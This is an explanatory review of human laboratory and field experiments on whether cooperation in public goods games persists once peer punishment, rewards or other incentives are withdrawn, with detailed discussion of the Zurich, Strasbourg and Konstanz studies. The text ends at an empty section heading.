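# Does cooperation last after sanctions are withdrawn? Evidence from human experiments

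## The public goods game and what could happen when sanctions end

Experiments on the withdrawal of sanctions study what people do after the end of a penalty, reward or inspection that had encouraged them to cooperate. Economists and psychologists have run most of them in laboratories, where small groups play for real money. They have run some outside the laboratory, with people such as parents at day-care centres and villagers who share a resource. The results conflict. Cooperation sometimes collapses as soon as the sanction ends and sometimes fades slowly. In some experiments it has fallen below the level seen among people who never faced a sanction, and in others it has carried over to situations the sanction never covered.

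Incentive programmes cost money and are usually temporary, so whether they are worth the cost depends partly on how people behave after they end.

Much of the laboratory work uses the public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps money or puts it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the money in the pot and divides it equally among the members. The game is a small-scale version of the problem of paying taxes or conserving a fishery, where everyone gains if all contribute, but each person gains a little more by letting others contribute instead.

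### The game in numbers

Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, used a standard version of the game at the University of Strasbourg. Four players each receive 20 tokens in every round. Each decides, without talking to the others, how many tokens to keep and how many to contribute. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including those who put in nothing. A player *i* who contributes *c*ᵢ tokens therefore earns

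πᵢ = 20 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)

Each token contributed produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who ends up 0.6 tokens poorer than if they had kept it.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
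| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

A player earns 12 tokens more (20 × 0.6) by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. If the other three contribute everything, the player earns 44 instead of 32; if they contribute nothing, 20 instead of 8. Someone who cares only about money should therefore free-ride, which means keeping their own tokens while sharing in what others contribute. If all four free-ride, each earns 20, although each would have earned 32 if all had contributed everything.

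Peer punishment adds a second stage to the round. The players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce their earnings. In the Strasbourg version each player could assign up to ten points to each other member; a point cost the punisher 0.25 tokens and the target one token. Earnings for the round become

Πᵢ = πᵢ − (points received) − 0.25 × (points assigned)

If the three contributors each assign four points to the lone free-rider with 44 tokens, the free-rider loses 12 tokens and ends with 32, the same amount contributing would have earned. One more point makes free-riding the worse choice. Only an expected loss above 12 tokens deters a player who cares about money alone from withholding everything. The same threshold applies to a central sanction, which is a penalty that an authority or the rules impose. If an inspector checks one round in four, the fine has to exceed 48 tokens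 to deter such a player.

Punishment also destroys money. In the example, the three punishers pay one token each and drop from 24 to 23, and the group total falls from 116 to 101. The punishers recover their tokens only if the free-rider contributes more in later rounds. A player interested in money would prefer that someone else pay for the punishment, which makes punishment itself a kind of public good.

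Withdrawing a sanction removes the expected loss but leaves the 12-token gain unchanged. If people responded only to payoffs, contributions would drop to zero in the next round. However, people contribute even before a sanction is introduced, and they pay to punish others, neither of which payoffs alone can explain. A forecast of what they will do after withdrawal therefore has to start from why they do these things.

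### Why contributions decay without sanctions

When people play the game repeatedly with no sanction, contributions usually start at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment and then fall, according to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*. They often drop sharply in the last rounds, a pattern economists call the end-game effect. The most common explanation involves conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more, or when they expect them to. Conditional cooperators contribute at first, but cut back when they see free-riders profit from their contributions. Other conditional cooperators notice the cuts and contribute less too.

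Researchers use the strategy method to identify conditional cooperators. Each participant first makes an ordinary contribution decision, then fills in a schedule stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The experimenter draws one member of each group at random and applies that member's schedule to what the other members actually gave, as *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes. A careless or dishonest schedule can therefore cost a participant money. Researchers then classify participants by their schedules. Free-riders enter zero throughout, conditional cooperators enter more as the others give more, and the remaining participants fit neither description.

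Urs Fischbacher and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2001, classified about half of their participants as conditional cooperators and a third as free-riders. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations and found that the original results largely held. But the proportions vary considerably between samples. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, 43.6 percent of participants were conditional cooperators and 24.8 percent were free-riders.

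The average schedule in that last sample shows how contributions can decay. Participants gave an average of 1.00 token when the others gave nothing, 6.22 when the others gave 10, and 9.98 when the others gave 20. If four people all followed this schedule and each expected the others to repeat their previous contributions, a round at 10 tokens would lead to rounds at about 6, then 4, then 3, and contributions would settle between 2 and 3 tokens. Because the average combines free-riders with people who match others closely, it doesn't show which of them lowers the group's contributions. To address this, Fischbacher and Gaechter (2008), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured people's schedules and beliefs and used them to simulate repeated play. They concluded that most people prefer to give somewhat less than the others do, and that this preference is enough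 to cause the decline.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) dispute that account in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They argue that many participants contribute at first because they misunderstand the payoffs, and stop as they learn that contributing loses money. Ordinary experiments cannot separate the two explanations, since players see both what others gave and what they themselves earned. To separate them, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 participants in Lausanne play nine rounds of the same four-player game with different information. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment in groups that saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent in groups that saw only the others' contributions. Showing players their earnings as well as the others' contributions sped up the decline, although anyone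 who understood the game could have calculated those earnings from the contributions. Before the main game, 82 percent of participants also contributed when their partners were computers, which cannot benefit from generosity.

These results make it hard to treat every early contribution as a sign of goodwill, but they are weaker evidence against conditional cooperation than Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points a round faster among people who saw what others gave than among people who saw nothing. Because the no-information treatment had only 21 groups, the estimate is also compatible with a difference of more than two points a round, which would matter over nine rounds.

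A third explanation, from research outside the laboratory, is that motivation and effort fade. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Members of each group were jointly liable for their loan, and all lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. The share of each monthly instalment that groups paid on time fell by 0.64 percentage points a month, jumped by 4.24 points on average when a new loan began, then fell again, faster with each loan. Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading motivation and effort, and their interviewees spoke of members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Learning does not explain this pattern well, because borrowers who had learned over a year that they could gain by free-riding would be unlikely to forget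 it when a new loan began.

The jump is an example of the restart effect, a rise in contributions when a game is stopped and restarted, even with the same rules. The lending data do not isolate this effect perfectly, because staff reminded borrowers of their obligations before each new loan. The effect also appeared in laboratory groups in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*. Contributions were higher in round 11, after a break, than in round 10 in every treatment except one in which low-contributing groups had faced elimination.

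The restart effect complicates studies of withdrawal, because removing a sanction nearly always means stopping the game, reading out new instructions and starting again. High contributions in the first rounds afterwards might result from the restart alone. Researchers can account for this by interrupting the control group, which plays the same number of rounds without ever facing the sanction, at the same point. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* describes one such control group, which stopped after ten rounds and then resumed without further instructions.

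### Punishment while it is in force

The evidence that punishment raises contributions while it lasts is fairly strong. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) pooled 187 comparisons from 76 papers. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) examined whether punishment leaves people richer. Their experiment was one of the largest single experiments to date, with 7,100 participants in 360 experimental conditions. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions, the cost of punishment and whether players could chat. They compared each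 game with punishment to an otherwise identical game without it. They looked for patterns in a first wave of 320 conditions, then tested those patterns in a second wave of 40 new conditions, following a preregistered plan.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale from 0, where nobody contributes, to 1, where everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. The drop in the second wave, from 0.72 to 0.68, was smaller and on its own just short of statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting, a loss of 44 percent, and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another, a gain of 29 percent.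 In the first wave, where the researchers had to group similar conditions to get usable estimates, the largest gain was 43 percent.

The most extreme results probably overstate how much the effect of punishment varies between settings. The researchers estimate that only about 37 percent of the variation between settings in the second wave reflects true differences, and the rest is noise from small samples. Some true differences clearly exist, however, because a statistical model built on the first wave predicted results in the second better than any of 553 human forecasters, 53 of them academics. Communication mattered most. Scrambling the information on whether players could chat increased the model's errors by 60 percent, over three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk. The ratio between what punishment costs the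 punisher and what it costs the target, which earlier research often studied, hardly helped the model's predictions.

MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), a press release that accompanied publication in *Science*, warns against reading these results as advice on real policies. The results also don't cover withdrawal, because they compare games with punishment to games without it. They do imply that two groups can have equally high contributions when sanctions end but very different histories. One group may have talked, agreed on what everybody should give and seldom punished anyone, while the other may have spent much of its income on penalties. There is little reason to expect both groups to behave the same way when the penalties stop.

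### What can happen after withdrawal

Contributions decay even without sanctions, so comparing a group with its own past reveals little about a sanction's lasting effect. For example, a control group might give 10 tokens in round 1 and 4 in round 16, while a second group gives 15 under punishment and 8 in round 16, just after punishment has ended. The second group's contributions have fallen by almost half, to below the control group's starting level, but they are still twice the control group's contributions in the same round. This comparison within the same round isolates the sanction's lasting effect. Persistence therefore means that cooperation after withdrawal stays above that of the control group in the same rounds.

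Lefebvre and Stenger set out three predictions. One is that if people contributed under the sanction only because it made contributing the cheaper choice, contributions should return to the control level once the sanction ends. Their motives and their views of each other would not have changed. This is the natural explanation for a prompt return, but a sanction might instead strengthen a habit of contributing and weaken the wish to contribute, and the two effects could cancel out.

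The second possibility is that cooperation persists, which could happen for several reasons. People may have learned something about the others, such as how many are willing to contribute. They may have formed a habit that continues for a while after sanctions end. They may have come to see themselves as cooperative and want to stay that way, or they may have adopted a norm.

A model of fairness that Lefebvre and Stenger use makes the explanation from beliefs exact. In this model, people dislike earning more than others as well as earning less, and β is how much it bothers a person to be one token ahead of the rest of the group. In a group where everyone contributes the same amount, a person who holds back one token gains 0.6 tokens and moves one token ahead of each of the others, whose earnings fall by 0.4. Holding back is therefore attractive only when β is below 0.6. If even one member's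 β is below 0.6, the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes. If all four members have a β above 0.6, any common contribution from 0 to 20 tokens is stable, because each member wants to match the rest.

A group of the second kind could contribute nothing for years because each member expects nothing from the others. A temporary sanction could raise contributions to 20 tokens, and members would have no reason to lower them after it ended. Their motives would not have changed, but they would now expect the others to contribute. In a group with one committed free-rider, the effect of the same sanction would last at most until the others noticed the free-riding.

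The last possibility is that contributions fall below the control level. The usual explanation is crowding out, in which an outside incentive causes people to lose their own motive to cooperate. Balliet and colleagues list several ways this could happen from earlier research, such as incentives undermining people's sense of acting freely or turning an ethical decision into a business decision. Wittek, van Bavel and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Understanding sustainable cooperation* when they write that formal monitoring and penalties in general reduce the inner motivation to cooperate, so that cooperation breaks down as soon as they are relaxed. Contributions have often stayed above the control level after a sanction ended.

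Contributions can fall below the control level without crowding out, because a sanction can also damage trust. When everyone contributes under threat of a fine, nobody can tell who would have contributed anyway, and a conditional cooperator may conclude that the others gave only because they had to. That person then gives less once the sanction is withdrawn, despite being as willing as before to cooperate with people who cooperate. Learning that the others contribute willingly would repair this loss of trust but would not reverse crowding out.

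The timing of any fall in contributions helps somewhat to tell these explanations apart. In the first round after withdrawal, nobody has yet seen how the others behave without the sanction, so a low contribution must come from a person's own motives or existing pessimism about the others. If contributions start high and then decline, this suggests that participants were too optimistic about the others and adjusted with experience. Asking participants each round what they expect the others to contribute would separate motives from beliefs more directly.

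### Why persistence does not prove that people have internalized a norm

Cooperation that persists after sanctions end does not by itself show norm internalization, which means coming to follow a rule for its own sake, without expecting reward or penalty. Internalization would produce persistence, because people who first cooperated because they had to would have come to think it right. But in the fairness model above, people also keep contributing fully forever, even though their values have not changed.

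In groups that stay together, a selfish player may also keep contributing for a time after sanctions end so that the others do too, while planning to stop near the end of the game. Confusion may play a part as well, if Burton-Chellew and Guérin are right about how people learn the game. While an effective sanction is in force, contributing is the profitable choice, and players who go by their earnings learn this. After the sanction is withdrawn, they may take several rounds to learn that this is no longer true, and their contributions in the meantime would look like persistence.

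To show that people have internalized the rule, experiments have to test them in situations where the other explanations predict that they will stop contributing. People who have internalized it should still contribute in the last round, when no future cooperation is at stake, and in a one-off encounter with strangers they learned nothing about under the sanction. Contributing among strangers is not enough evidence by itself, because a habit could also carry over to them. A stronger test is to place a known free-rider in the group. Conditional cooperators should then contribute less, while people who contribute because they think it is right should not reduce their contributions.

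Even this test depends on which rule people have internalized. Many people may think everyone should do their share as long as the others do theirs. Someone who had fully internalized that rule would stop contributing when grouped with a free-rider, and would look the same in the data as someone who had only updated a belief.

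## Peer punishment removed from the public goods game

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would pay to punish free-riders even when they had nothing to gain from it. Withdrawal was not their main question, but in three of their five sessions participants played first with punishment and then without it, so the results also show what happened when punishment ended. Several later experiments on peer punishment copied this design.

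### The Zurich experiment

In January and February 1996, 112 students at the University of Zurich played the four-player game described above, with the same endowment and returns. Each session had two parts of ten rounds, one with punishment and one without. The players knew that the first part would last ten rounds, but they learned only after it ended that a "new experiment" of ten more rounds would follow. People who began with punishment therefore could not prepare for its removal.

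A player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the other members, and each point took away 10 percent of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Light punishment was therefore cheap, and it could make free-riding unprofitable. In the earlier example, one point from each of the others would have cut the lone free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 tokens that contributing would have paid.

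In two sessions the groups stayed together for all 20 rounds. In the other three, the computer sorted the 24 people in the room into new groups of four every round. This reshuffling left selfish players almost no reason to contribute just to keep others contributing. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a personal reputation or take revenge for a choice in an earlier round.

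The table gives average contributions in tokens, calculated from the group and session figures that Fehr and Gächter report.

| Groups | Order | All punished rounds | Last punished round | All unpunished rounds | Last unpunished round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (4 groups) | Punishment first | 16.1 | 18.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Fixed (6 groups) | Punishment second | 17.6 | 18.3 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Changing (48 people) | Punishment first | 11.9 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
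| Changing (24 people) | Punishment second | 10.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Contributions dropped as soon as punishment ended, in round 11, in both fixed and changing groups. Fehr and Gächter show the round-11 averages only in graphs, but the figures in the table allow a rough estimate. If contributions in the fixed groups fell in a straight line to 3.6 tokens, they must have started at about 11 to average 7.4. In the changing groups, where the decline levelled off in round 18, the same calculation gives a start of about 6. On these estimates, about half or more of the total fall came in round 11, before anyone had seen how the others would behave without punishment.

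Learning alone does not easily explain this initial change. In a longer working paper also titled *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) point out that people who repeated whatever had paid best so far would not have changed their contributions so abruptly. Many players evidently understood what the new rules implied and acted on it immediately. The slower decline over the following rounds is compatible with any of the explanations for ordinary decay.

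The working paper also describes two sessions in which 48 people played six rounds with punishment and six without, never meeting the same person twice within either part. Contributions in the rounds without punishment did not differ significantly from those in the changing groups, so the slight chance of meeting the same people again probably had little influence on contributions in the changing groups.

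Groups varied widely around these averages. In one fixed group, all four members contributed 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. Ten rounds later, the group's average was 6.3 tokens with a standard deviation of 9.5, and the only contributions that fit both figures are 20, 5, 0 and 0. Another group cooperated a good deal without punishment, averaging 10.6 tokens over the ten unpunished rounds, more than any other group in either order. Its average in the final round was only 1.0, so it must have averaged more than 11 tokens over the first nine.

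### Comparing the two orders

Fehr and Gächter ran some sessions in the reverse order to check whether playing one part affected behaviour in the other. Fixed groups that had just cooperated at a high level for ten rounds with punishment contributed an average of 7.4 tokens after it was removed. This was about the same as the 7.6 tokens contributed by fixed groups that had not yet faced punishment.

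In the changing groups, people who had already played with punishment gave 3.4 tokens on average, compared with 4.5 among those who had not. This difference could be a sign of crowding out, but the evidence is weak. The higher average comes from a single session in which all 24 people mixed with one another. The lower one comes from two sessions, which averaged 2.7 and 4.0 tokens and so differed more from each other than the two averages do.

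A more basic difficulty is that the comparison sets rounds 11 to 20 against rounds 1 to 10. Nobody in Zurich played 20 rounds without punishment, so there is no control group for measuring persistence. In the fixed groups that began without punishment, contributions had fallen to 3.0 tokens by round 10, and the data don't show what would have happened if those groups had restarted and continued without it. If the restart had lifted contributions only to 5 tokens before they declined again, they might have averaged 3 or 4, and the 7.4 tokens in groups with a history of punishment would indicate substantial persistence. But contributions might have averaged 7 or 8 if the restart had returned them to their first-round level, in which case there would have been no persistence.

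Contributions do not always decline steadily in groups without sanctions. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024), groups at the University of Guelph in Canada played 40 rounds. In the groups with no sanctions, contributions fell at first, recovered to their initial level about halfway through, and then slowly fell again. The researchers could not explain the recovery. The Strasbourg experiments in the next section include the control group that was missing in Zurich.

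In Zurich, players saw each group member's contribution when they could punish but only the group total when they could not, so withdrawing punishment also removed information. This probably explains little of the fall in contributions, because Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions in which players who could not punish saw every contribution, and these players gave as much as those who saw only the total.

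The reverse order, in which punishment was introduced partway through, is easier to interpret. All six fixed groups that started without punishment contributed more in round 11, when they could first punish, than in round 1. They finished at 18.3 tokens, compared with 18.1 in the groups that started with punishment, so their earlier failure to cooperate did no visible harm. In both orders, the rules in force explained contributions far better than the players' earlier experience did.

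### Removing expressed disapproval

A punishment point costs the target money and also shows that somebody disapproves. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues separated these two effects in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), using experiments at Purdue University in the United States and at a university in Lyon. Each session had three parts of ten rounds, with sanctions only in the middle part. In twelve fixed groups, members could punish each other under the Zurich rules. In another eleven, they could express disapproval by giving each other zero to ten points, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

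Average contributions rose from 6.03 tokens in the first ten rounds to 11.14 under monetary punishment, and from 6.55 to 8.97 under disapproval. The two sanctions worked about equally well for their first five rounds, but by round 20 contributions were significantly higher under monetary punishment. After the sanctions were withdrawn, contributions fell to similar levels in both treatments. All 23 groups gave less on average in the last ten rounds than in the middle ten.

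The fall in contributions after disapproval ended is the more informative of the two because the payoffs had not changed, so the loss of a financial deterrent cannot explain it. These groups had lost a way to shame each other, and perhaps a way to warn each other. In a fixed group, a player who expresses disapproval may also be threatening to contribute less in future. Masclet and colleagues found some support for this second role when they tried disapproval in groups that changed every round, where such a threat has little force. Contributions in those groups averaged only 4.97 tokens during the middle part.

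However, some of the fall may be ordinary decay. In the Guelph experiment, Sparks and colleagues let 14 groups express disapproval through all 40 rounds and 16 others use monetary punishment. Disapproval initially raised contributions about as much as punishment did. But under disapproval they peaked in round 7 and then declined, and in the last seven rounds they were no higher than in groups with no sanction. Contributions under punishment continued to rise. The researchers attribute the decline to people learning to ignore disapproval once they see that it has no consequences. If the same thing was happening at Purdue and Lyon, contributions would have continued to fall after round 20 even if players had kept the option.

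Masclet and colleagues have a baseline from the ten rounds before the sanction, which the Zurich sessions that began with punishment lack. Two of the groups with monetary punishment and four of those with disapproval contributed no more during the sanction than before it. Contributions then fell in every group, so at least these six contributed less after the sanction than before it. This looks like crowding out, but 30 rounds of decay could produce the same result, and again no control group played all 30 rounds without a sanction.

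Comparing the two sanctions offers a limited test. If fines turned contributing into a matter of money while disapproval left people's motives intact, groups that had used fines should have contributed less afterwards than groups that had used disapproval. They did not contribute significantly less, and their higher cooperation in the middle part had no clear lasting benefit. With only 23 groups, a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

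### Temporary incentives with a control group

In an experiment at the University of Konstanz, Bruttel and Friehe (2011, *Path dependence in public-good games*) compared groups in the same rounds to test whether favourable conditions in the first ten rounds would still affect contributions in the next ten. They assigned 164 students to 41 fixed groups. Peer punishment remained possible in all 20 rounds, so the experiment shows what happens when an incentive is weakened rather than withdrawn.

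In the control groups, each contributed token paid 0.3 tokens to every member, and taking one token from another player cost the punisher 0.5. A second set of groups had a higher return of 0.5 tokens per member for the first ten rounds. In a third set, punishment cost half as much during those rounds, 0.25 tokens for each token taken. From round 11, all groups played under the control groups' terms. All participants knew from the start that something might change after round 10, but not what or in which direction.

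The higher return raised contributions while it lasted, and some of the increase remained after it ended. Groups that had received it gave more than the control groups in round 11 (p = 0.02) and in round 12 (p = 0.051, just above the usual 5 percent threshold). From round 13 onwards the difference was no longer statistically significant. Groups that had been given cheaper punishment did not differ significantly from the control groups in any later round.

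Cheaper punishment had not significantly raised contributions in the first ten rounds either (p = 0.28), and players had assigned about as many points at the low price as the control groups did at the normal one. These groups may therefore have had little extra cooperation to carry over. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens to cooperation produced by punishment, and it does not show that such cooperation disappears faster than cooperation produced by a better return.

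Bruttel and Friehe also asked participants before rounds 1 and 11 what they expected the others to contribute over the next ten rounds. In the high-return groups, the others at first contributed more than people had expected. That surprise may have made them more confident in each other and helped keep contributions up for a round or two after the return fell. In the groups where punishment had been cheap, people expected the others to contribute more after round 10 than they did. They also punished somewhat less than the control groups did at the same price, though the difference was not statistically significant. Disappointment with the others and a weaker threat of punishment could together explain why their contributions declined.

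Between rounds 11–15 and rounds 16–20, contributions fell in the vast majority of groups that had experienced either temporary advantage, while they held steady or rose in most control groups. Bruttel and Friehe say only that this decline may mean temporary incentives do harm later on. The groups that had the temporary advantages did not contribute significantly less than the control groups in any single round, and the game ended before a longer trend could show.

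### How much depends on the group

The control average in Konstanz was nearly flat because rising and falling groups cancelled out. *The Seeds of Success* (Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi, 2023) is mainly about such differences between groups. It examines the effects of playing order in Istanbul, where Herrmann and colleagues had earlier run the game as part of a 2008 comparison of 16 cities. Their groups always played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it, and punishment did not significantly raise contributions in Istanbul. Gürdal and colleagues recruited from the same university, but 15 of their groups played only without punishment and 15 others only with it.

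This time punishment did make a significant difference, with contributions averaging 10.9 tokens, compared with 6.1 without it. In the 2008 experiment, the punished rounds had averaged only 7.1. The two experiments already differed when punishment began. Groups new to the game started at 9.1 tokens, while those that had just played ten unpunished rounds started at 6.5.

Gürdal and colleagues conclude that earlier play without sanctions had damaged cooperation. This is plausible, since contributions had decayed by the time punishment began, but they compared two separate experiments rather than randomly assigning groups to different histories. Their conclusion also contrasts with the Zurich results, where groups that had first played without punishment recovered completely. Starting without sanctions may do more lasting harm in some populations than in others.

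Within the new experiment, the first round largely determined how a punished group would fare. Every group that began above 8.75 tokens finished at 12.25 or more, while groups that started low tended to stay low. To find out why, the researchers estimated how individual players adjusted from one round to the next. A player who had given less than the others, and who then decided to give more, typically moved to

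0.511 × (own last contribution) + 0.473 × (others' average) + 0.399 × (punishment points received) + 0.151 × (round number)

Someone who gave 4 tokens in round 1 while the others averaged 12, and who received three punishment points, would give about 9 in round 2. Players who had given at least as much as the others and then cut back followed a similar rule, except that being punished made them cut back further. Someone who gave 12 tokens while the others averaged 8, and who received one point, would drop to about 8. This matters in Istanbul, where players in the 2008 experiment often punished high contributors.

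Both rules pull each player towards the rest of the group, so a group's early contribution level tends to last. Gürdal and colleagues built a simulation on such rules, including estimated rules for when players changed their contribution and whom they punished. They entered only the real contributions from the first round. For most groups, the simulated contributions followed the actual ones closely over all ten rounds.

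Persistent differences of this kind make small withdrawal experiments risky to interpret. Only four fixed groups in Zurich moved from punishment to no punishment, and replacing one or two of them could have changed the average noticeably. The Istanbul rules describe players who still face punishment, so they cannot predict what such groups will do. Without punishment, high early contributions may do less to prevent a later decline. The Zurich group that gave more than 11 tokens on average for nine rounds without punishment finished lower than the other three.

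## Punishment, reward and advice removed: the Strasbourg experiments

At the University of Strasbourg, Lefebvre and Stenger included the control condition that was missing in Zurich, and they tested four incentives instead of one. They placed 200 participants in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of five conditions. The control groups played the ordinary public goods game for 30 rounds. The other groups had an incentive for the first 15 rounds and played the ordinary game for the last 15. Everyone learned this schedule at the start, whereas in Zurich the second part came as a surprise.

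In one condition, players could punish each other under the rules described earlier. In another, they could express disapproval by assigning free points that did not affect earnings. The other two conditions used rewards instead. A monetary reward point cost the giver 0.25 tokens and paid the receiver one token, while an approval point was free and had no monetary value.

Each point of monetary reward added 0.75 tokens to the group's earnings, although Lefebvre and Stenger describe the reward as pure redistribution. If all four members gave each other the maximum in a round, each would receive 30 tokens and pay 7.5. That gain of 22.5 is almost twice the 12 tokens each would gain if the whole group moved from contributing nothing to contributing everything. A group could therefore have done well by trading rewards without contributing, so the rewards encouraged contributions only if players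 gave them to people who contributed.

The table shows average contributions per player, in tokens out of 20.

| Condition | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–25 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Monetary punishment | 15.1 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Disapproval | 12.9 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Monetary reward | 12.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
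| Approval | 15.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

All four incentives raised contributions while they lasted. Over rounds 16 to 30 as a whole, all four groups of former incentive users gave significantly more than the control groups, so cooperation persisted in the sense defined earlier. The difference was no longer significant after round 20 for groups that had used disapproval, or after round 25 for those that had used monetary reward. Only the groups that had used monetary punishment or approval still gave significantly more in the last five rounds.

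In round 16, contributions dropped by about a quarter in groups where punishment or reward had involved money, but not in groups where players had only expressed approval or disapproval. Some people had evidently been contributing for the money and stopped when it was no longer at stake. The later decline in the approval and disapproval groups fits people adjusting to what others did, although ordinary decay would look much the same.

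### Choosing the right baseline

The results differ when the comparison is with the control groups' first 15 rounds, in which contributions averaged 7.3 tokens. This comparison is more suitable if a restart effect raised contributions after withdrawal, because the control groups had just started playing. After withdrawal, the groups that had used monetary punishment, monetary reward or approval did not differ significantly from that average, and the groups that had used disapproval gave significantly less.

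| Incentive removed | Difference from control, rounds 16–30 | Difference from control, rounds 1–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary punishment | +5.9 | +1.6 |
| Disapproval | +2.1 | −2.2 |
| Monetary reward | +4.5 | +0.2 |
| Approval | +5.2 | +0.9 |

The pattern over time is similar too. In the first three five-round blocks of the experiment, the control groups gave 9.9, 6.8 and 5.1 tokens. Groups that had lost monetary rewards gave 9.8, 8.0 and 4.7 in the three blocks after the removal. Contributions after monetary punishment was removed started at much the same level but declined more slowly, ending at 7.4.

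The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In *Long-lasting effects of temporary incentives in public good games*, an earlier working paper on the same four incentives, Lefebvre and Stenger concluded that none had a lasting effect, because contributions immediately fell to the control groups' initial level. In the 2020 article, they conclude that all four did, because contributions stayed above the control groups' level in the same rounds. They add that a restart effect could account for this difference, and that they cannot measure one because the control groups played without a stop.

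The two columns in the table give a rough range for the lasting effect. If ending an incentive causes no restart effect, the control groups' actual rounds 16 to 30 are the right comparison, and monetary punishment left contributions 5.9 tokens higher. If a restart would have returned the control groups completely to their early behaviour, the lasting effect is only 1.6 tokens, which could be due to chance. The second assumption is probably too strong. Cooperation among the borrowers that Sabin and colleagues followed in Sierra Leone declined faster after each restart, so a restarted control group that behaved like them would contribute less on average than a new one.

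*Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* describes an experiment at the University of Valencia that included the control group the Strasbourg experiments lacked. Some control groups played 20 rounds without a surprise restart, while others unexpectedly restarted after ten. Contributions were significantly lower in the second half than in the first in the groups without the surprise, but not in the groups that restarted.

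Other groups in Valencia played the first ten rounds under the threat that the lowest-earning third of groups would be excluded from the rest of the game, and they contributed 92 percent of their endowment. In the ten rounds after the threat had passed, the remaining groups contributed 62 percent, compared with 25 percent in the control groups. The difference remained when the researchers compared them only with the restarted control groups, so the restart effect cannot explain all of it.

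The comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the groups that lost, although they had also contributed a lot. Even if the survivors had given everything in the first ten rounds, the losing groups must have averaged at least 76 percent for the overall average to be 92. The survivors' advantage was also temporary. Their contributions fell from 85 percent in round 11 to 28 percent in round 20, when they no longer differed significantly from those of the control groups.

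Another explanation for the Strasbourg results is that the incentives postponed the usual decay. After 15 rounds, members of the control groups had seen contributions fall to about 5 tokens and had little reason to expect better, while members of the other groups had seen high contributions throughout. The latter may have entered round 16 about as hopeful as newcomers and then gone through the same disappointment 15 rounds later than the control groups. This would count as persistence, but it would not require any change in what people wanted.

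### Did rewards last longer than punishment?

Lefebvre and Stenger write in their abstract that rewards had "much stronger persistent effects" than sanctions, but they contradict this in their results, where they write that monetary punishment had stronger persistent effects than the other incentives.

Groups that had used monetary punishment gave the most on average over rounds 16 to 30. Their lead over the control groups also shrank the least, from 6.9 tokens in the first five of those rounds to 5.4 in the last five. The lead fell from 6.0 to 2.7 tokens after monetary reward and from 7.4 to 3.0 after approval. But the overall averages after monetary punishment (8.9 tokens) and approval (8.2) are too close to rank with ten groups each, and Lefebvre and Stenger report no test that directly compares the incentives in these rounds.

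The claim in the abstract holds if one pools the two kinds of reward, and likewise the two kinds of punishment. After withdrawal, the reward groups averaged about 7.9 tokens and the punishment groups 7.0. This difference is due to disapproval, whose effect faded much faster than that of monetary punishment.

Persistence can also be measured as the share of an incentive's original effect that remained after withdrawal. Monetary reward raised contributions by 5.5 tokens over the first 15 rounds, and 4.5 tokens of that increase, or 82 percent, remained afterwards. For monetary punishment, the share was 76 percent. However, monetary reward hardly raised contributions in the first five rounds, which makes its original effect look small. Measured against the effect in rounds 11 to 15, just before withdrawal, punishment kept 64 percent of its effect and monetary reward 53 percent.

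### Points received and later contributions

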